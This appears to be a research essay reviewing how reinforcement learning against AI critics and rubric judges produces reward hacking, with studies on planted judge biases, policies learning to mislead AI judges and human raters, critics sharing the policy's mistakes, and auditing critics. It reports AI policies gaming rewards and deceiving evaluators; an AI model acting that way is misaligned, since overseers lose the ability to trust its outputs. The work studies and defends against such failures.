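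1. Training raises the critic's score, whatever produces that score.
2. An error that the critic misses can earn as much reward as a correct answer.
3. Training therefore removes errors that the critic catches, and may multiply those it misses.
4. If people can see some of those errors, their opportunity to correct the critic grows.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 outputs contain an error. The critic catches 90 of these errors, and a person would catch 4 of the 10 it misses. After training, the outputs contain only 10 errors of the kind the critic catches, but 60 of the kind it misses. If the person still catches 40% of those 60, they find 24 errors that the critic misses, up from 4. The critic's recall falls from 90% to 14%, although the critic has not changed.

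*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the third step by planting known biases in an AI judge. The judge gave its normal score plus a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. In six of eight settings, the total score kept rising while the normal score stalled or fell. A small model scored 42.8 on a medical benchmark before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

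Those biases were deliberate, but *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied the natural mistakes of two AI judges, one weak and one strong. Each judge scored answers to medical and science questions against a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria. At regular intervals, the researchers measured how many of the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

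| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Exploitation grew during training with the weak judge, as the argument predicts, but not with the strong judge. The opportunity for human raters may therefore grow much less once critics are good. The panel may also have missed mistakes that it shared with the judges.

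*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) gives further evidence that exploitation is not inevitable. Its average AI reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy during 100 steps of training. But four of the six cases of exploitation that Wang and colleagues found began after step 100. Steps in different experiments are not directly comparable, but 100 may be too few for exploitation to appear.

It may be possible to predict where exploitation will start. For each kind of bad answer, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied the rate at which the policy produced it before training by the rate at which the judge wrongly accepted it. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest product. The judge's error rate alone predicted that flaw in only 6 of them. A flaw that looks serious in a test of the critic may therefore matter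 little if the policy never produces the kind of answer that exploits it.

Exploitation occurred only on hard questions. The training method compares several answers to the same question, and on a hard one, a wrongly accepted answer may be the only one that earns a reward. This suggests people should focus their checks on hard questions. However, Lyu and colleagues had deliberately taught the policy to produce some bad answers before training, and policies without that preparation showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

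### Whether the check has to be human

A second AI judge could also look for exploitation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes scoring the policy every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A widening gap between the two scores is a warning sign of exploitation. AI judges can be very good at this. In *EvilGenie* (2025), GPT-5 looked for cheating on unambiguous programming problems and made one false accusation, with no known misses. The paper notes that AI judges have done worse on larger codebases.

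But a policy can learn to mislead judges that took no part in its training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges on a stronger model's verdicts, then trained policies to score well with the small judges. Some policies also scored very highly with the stronger model. One, built on a model with 8 billion parameters, won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons judged by GPT-4.1 and ranked above several leading models.

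The researchers then read the outputs and found that the policy was not doing what users had asked. The problem had not shown up in any AI score, but a person could see it by reading a few outputs. This is strong evidence for having people read samples during training, though not for having them rate everything.

Developers can also add human labels to the training signal. Miranda and colleagues' 2025 method, which Ding and colleagues describe, predicts how well a reward model would perform with different mixtures of human and AI labels, then chooses a mixture. The experiments covered reward models and choosing the best of several answers, so they don't show whether the benefit holds when a policy trains against the resulting reward model. Once a policy trains against these labels, they also no longer provide a separate check on it.

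### Policies can learn to mislead people too

If training can exploit an AI critic's weaknesses, it can also exploit a human rater's. The best-known experiment on this is by Wen and colleagues (2024). They recruited 35 people to judge answers about long stories and 10 programming students to judge code, and paid them more for correct judgements. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

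For the stories, one reward model was trained on general chatbot preferences and another on judgements of similar answers. For the code, a program received a reward if it passed two simple tests.

| | Stories, general reward | Stories, specific reward | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Human judgements that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
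| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The arrows run from before RLHF to after it. The students spent slightly longer on programs generated after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness does not explain the change.

The story experiments left out most of the text, so their numbers are a poor guide to normal training. Chandna and colleagues found that the code experiment also cut off about a third of the programming prompts and limited answer length, which may have encouraged dense programs that people found hard to read. They also point out that training on feedback from users, rather than paid raters, has misled people in real products.

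The code experiment is still instructive because its reward included no human ratings. Wen and colleagues had chosen the two tests to imitate how people check programs. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. The policy learned to exploit the tests, and people had similar weaknesses.

The same could happen with a critic, especially one that learned from human ratings. Keeping people's verdicts out of the training signal therefore helps, but it does not guarantee that people will notice what the critic misses. Their chance of doing so grows only if their blind spots differ from the critic's.

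This also determines how many outputs people need to check. If a share f of outputs contains a learned error and a person recognises it with probability h, the chance of finding at least one in k random checks is

1 − (1 − fh)^k

If 5% of outputs contain a particular error and people recognise it 80% of the time, 75 checks give about a 95% chance of finding it. If they recognise it only 20% of the time, they need about 300 checks for the same chance. If they can't recognise it at all, no number of checks is enough. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check their own models can be misled in the same way.

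Training pressure is therefore a reason to have people with enough time and skill make repeated spot checks, particularly on hard questions and outputs the critic scores highly. Quick ratings of every output would help less, and using them as a reward would give the policy another target to optimize.

### A critic that shares the policy's faults

Average accuracy counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes matter far more than others. If 20 of 10,000 outputs are dangerous, a critic that approves all 20 and judges the rest correctly is still 99.8% accurate. A critic that comes from the same model as the policy may be most likely to fail where the policy does, in which case agreement between them is weak evidence that an output is safe. A critic might also behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, which its test accuracy would not reveal. In both cases, an outside check by a human rater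 can be worth having even if the rater is less accurate overall.

Shared mistakes are easier to study than deliberate ones. Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was right more often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, compared with 41% for the small Qwen model).

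Hossain and colleagues found that leading judges share many mistakes, so using a critic from another company may not be enough. A different kind of AI judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of these may not be true errors, since the human raters sometimes disagreed or may have followed unwritten conventions.

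In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents take improper shortcuts, two AI judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. A person gave a clear verdict on 23 cases where the judges agreed, and disagreed with them in 5. The researchers picked difficult cases, so this is not an estimate of the judges' overall error rate, and the person may sometimes have been wrong. But the result is a reason to have people check cases where AI judges agree, as well as cases where they disagree.

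None of this helps if the person simply adopts the critic's verdict. This is a practical concern because assisted raters in the experiment by Shi and colleagues corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes than unaided raters did. On detailed plans for unsafe household tasks, accuracy was 89.7% without assistance, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of assistance.

The argument therefore supports having people judge outputs before they see the critic's verdict, and letting them act when they disagree with it. It works best for spot checks of the most consequential outputs. Rating every one of these makes sense only if there are few enough to examine properly. Random checks are an inefficient way to find rare dangerous outputs. In the example with 20 dangerous outputs, a person who recognised half of them would need to check about 3,000 random outputs to have a 95% chance of finding one.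 A developer could instead test the critic on known dangerous outputs, so that people check the critic rather than the policy's outputs.

### Who checks the critic

Critics learn what counts as a good answer from human labels or from standards that people wrote. To measure how well a critic works, a developer has to compare its verdicts with labels they trust. An old comparison may no longer apply after the policy, the task or the critic changes. If a critic replaces human raters, their job may therefore change from rating outputs to auditing the critic.

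*PromptOps* (2026) describes a job in which people specify what the critic should look for, review its failures and update its instructions. Each update can expose new failures.

There may be far less of this work than there was of rating. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people verified an initial set of preference labels, focusing on examples like those the reward model got wrong or predicted with low confidence. Reward models trained in this first stage then selected data on a much larger scale without further human supervision.

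Developers can also reuse old labels. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 500 comparisons for each of 12 biases from an existing set of human preferences. They had a model add irrelevant features, such as extra length or a confident tone, to see whether these changed a judge's verdict. Training on similar examples reduced the biases without much loss of general ability. The method needed almost no new human ratings, but it can only find biases that someone has thought to test for.

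Very small audits can mislead. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used 20 human-labelled examples to tune a judge and 10 to test it, and the judge's agreement with people rose from 0.80 to 0.86. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tuned a judge until it matched human labels on 12 items in a subset of 15 (80%), but on the full set of 54 it matched only 28 (51.9%). If its verdicts on those 15 stayed the same, it matched people on only 16 of the other 39 (41%).

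The two studies do not necessarily conflict, since some tasks are easier to judge and the first study tested its judge on examples it had not used for tuning. But ten examples are too few to establish a six-point improvement. Even a larger audit can be tiny compared with the number of verdicts it supports. Lyu and colleagues checked 200 of their automatic answer checker's verdicts by hand and found 195 correct, but each of their training runs produced 76,800 answers. Maths problems with whole-number answers are also unusually easy to check, so auditing a critic for open-ended advice would take more people and time.

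How an auditor picks examples also matters. Auditors find more mistakes by checking difficult cases, but they need a random sample to estimate how often the critic is wrong. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) had two people independently label samples of 15 decisions by its AI judges. Against their labels, the judges had a precision of 91% and a recall of 86%. This was enough to show that the judges broadly measured what the researchers intended, but samples of this size would probably miss a rare fault.

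Auditing whether a critic follows its instructions won't reveal that the instructions are bad. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy on medical questions with the strong judge, AI judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy's answer to the original model's on 85.8% of questions, but the same judges preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't use the rubric. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much less concise.

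About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% depended on being correct or leaving something out. On HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics, the share for correctness or omission was 22.5%, so human authors may be somewhat better at penalising faults. People therefore have a role in writing standards as well as in auditing. AI judges detected the decline in these answers, but someone still had to decide how much extra detail is worth if it comes with more mistakes.
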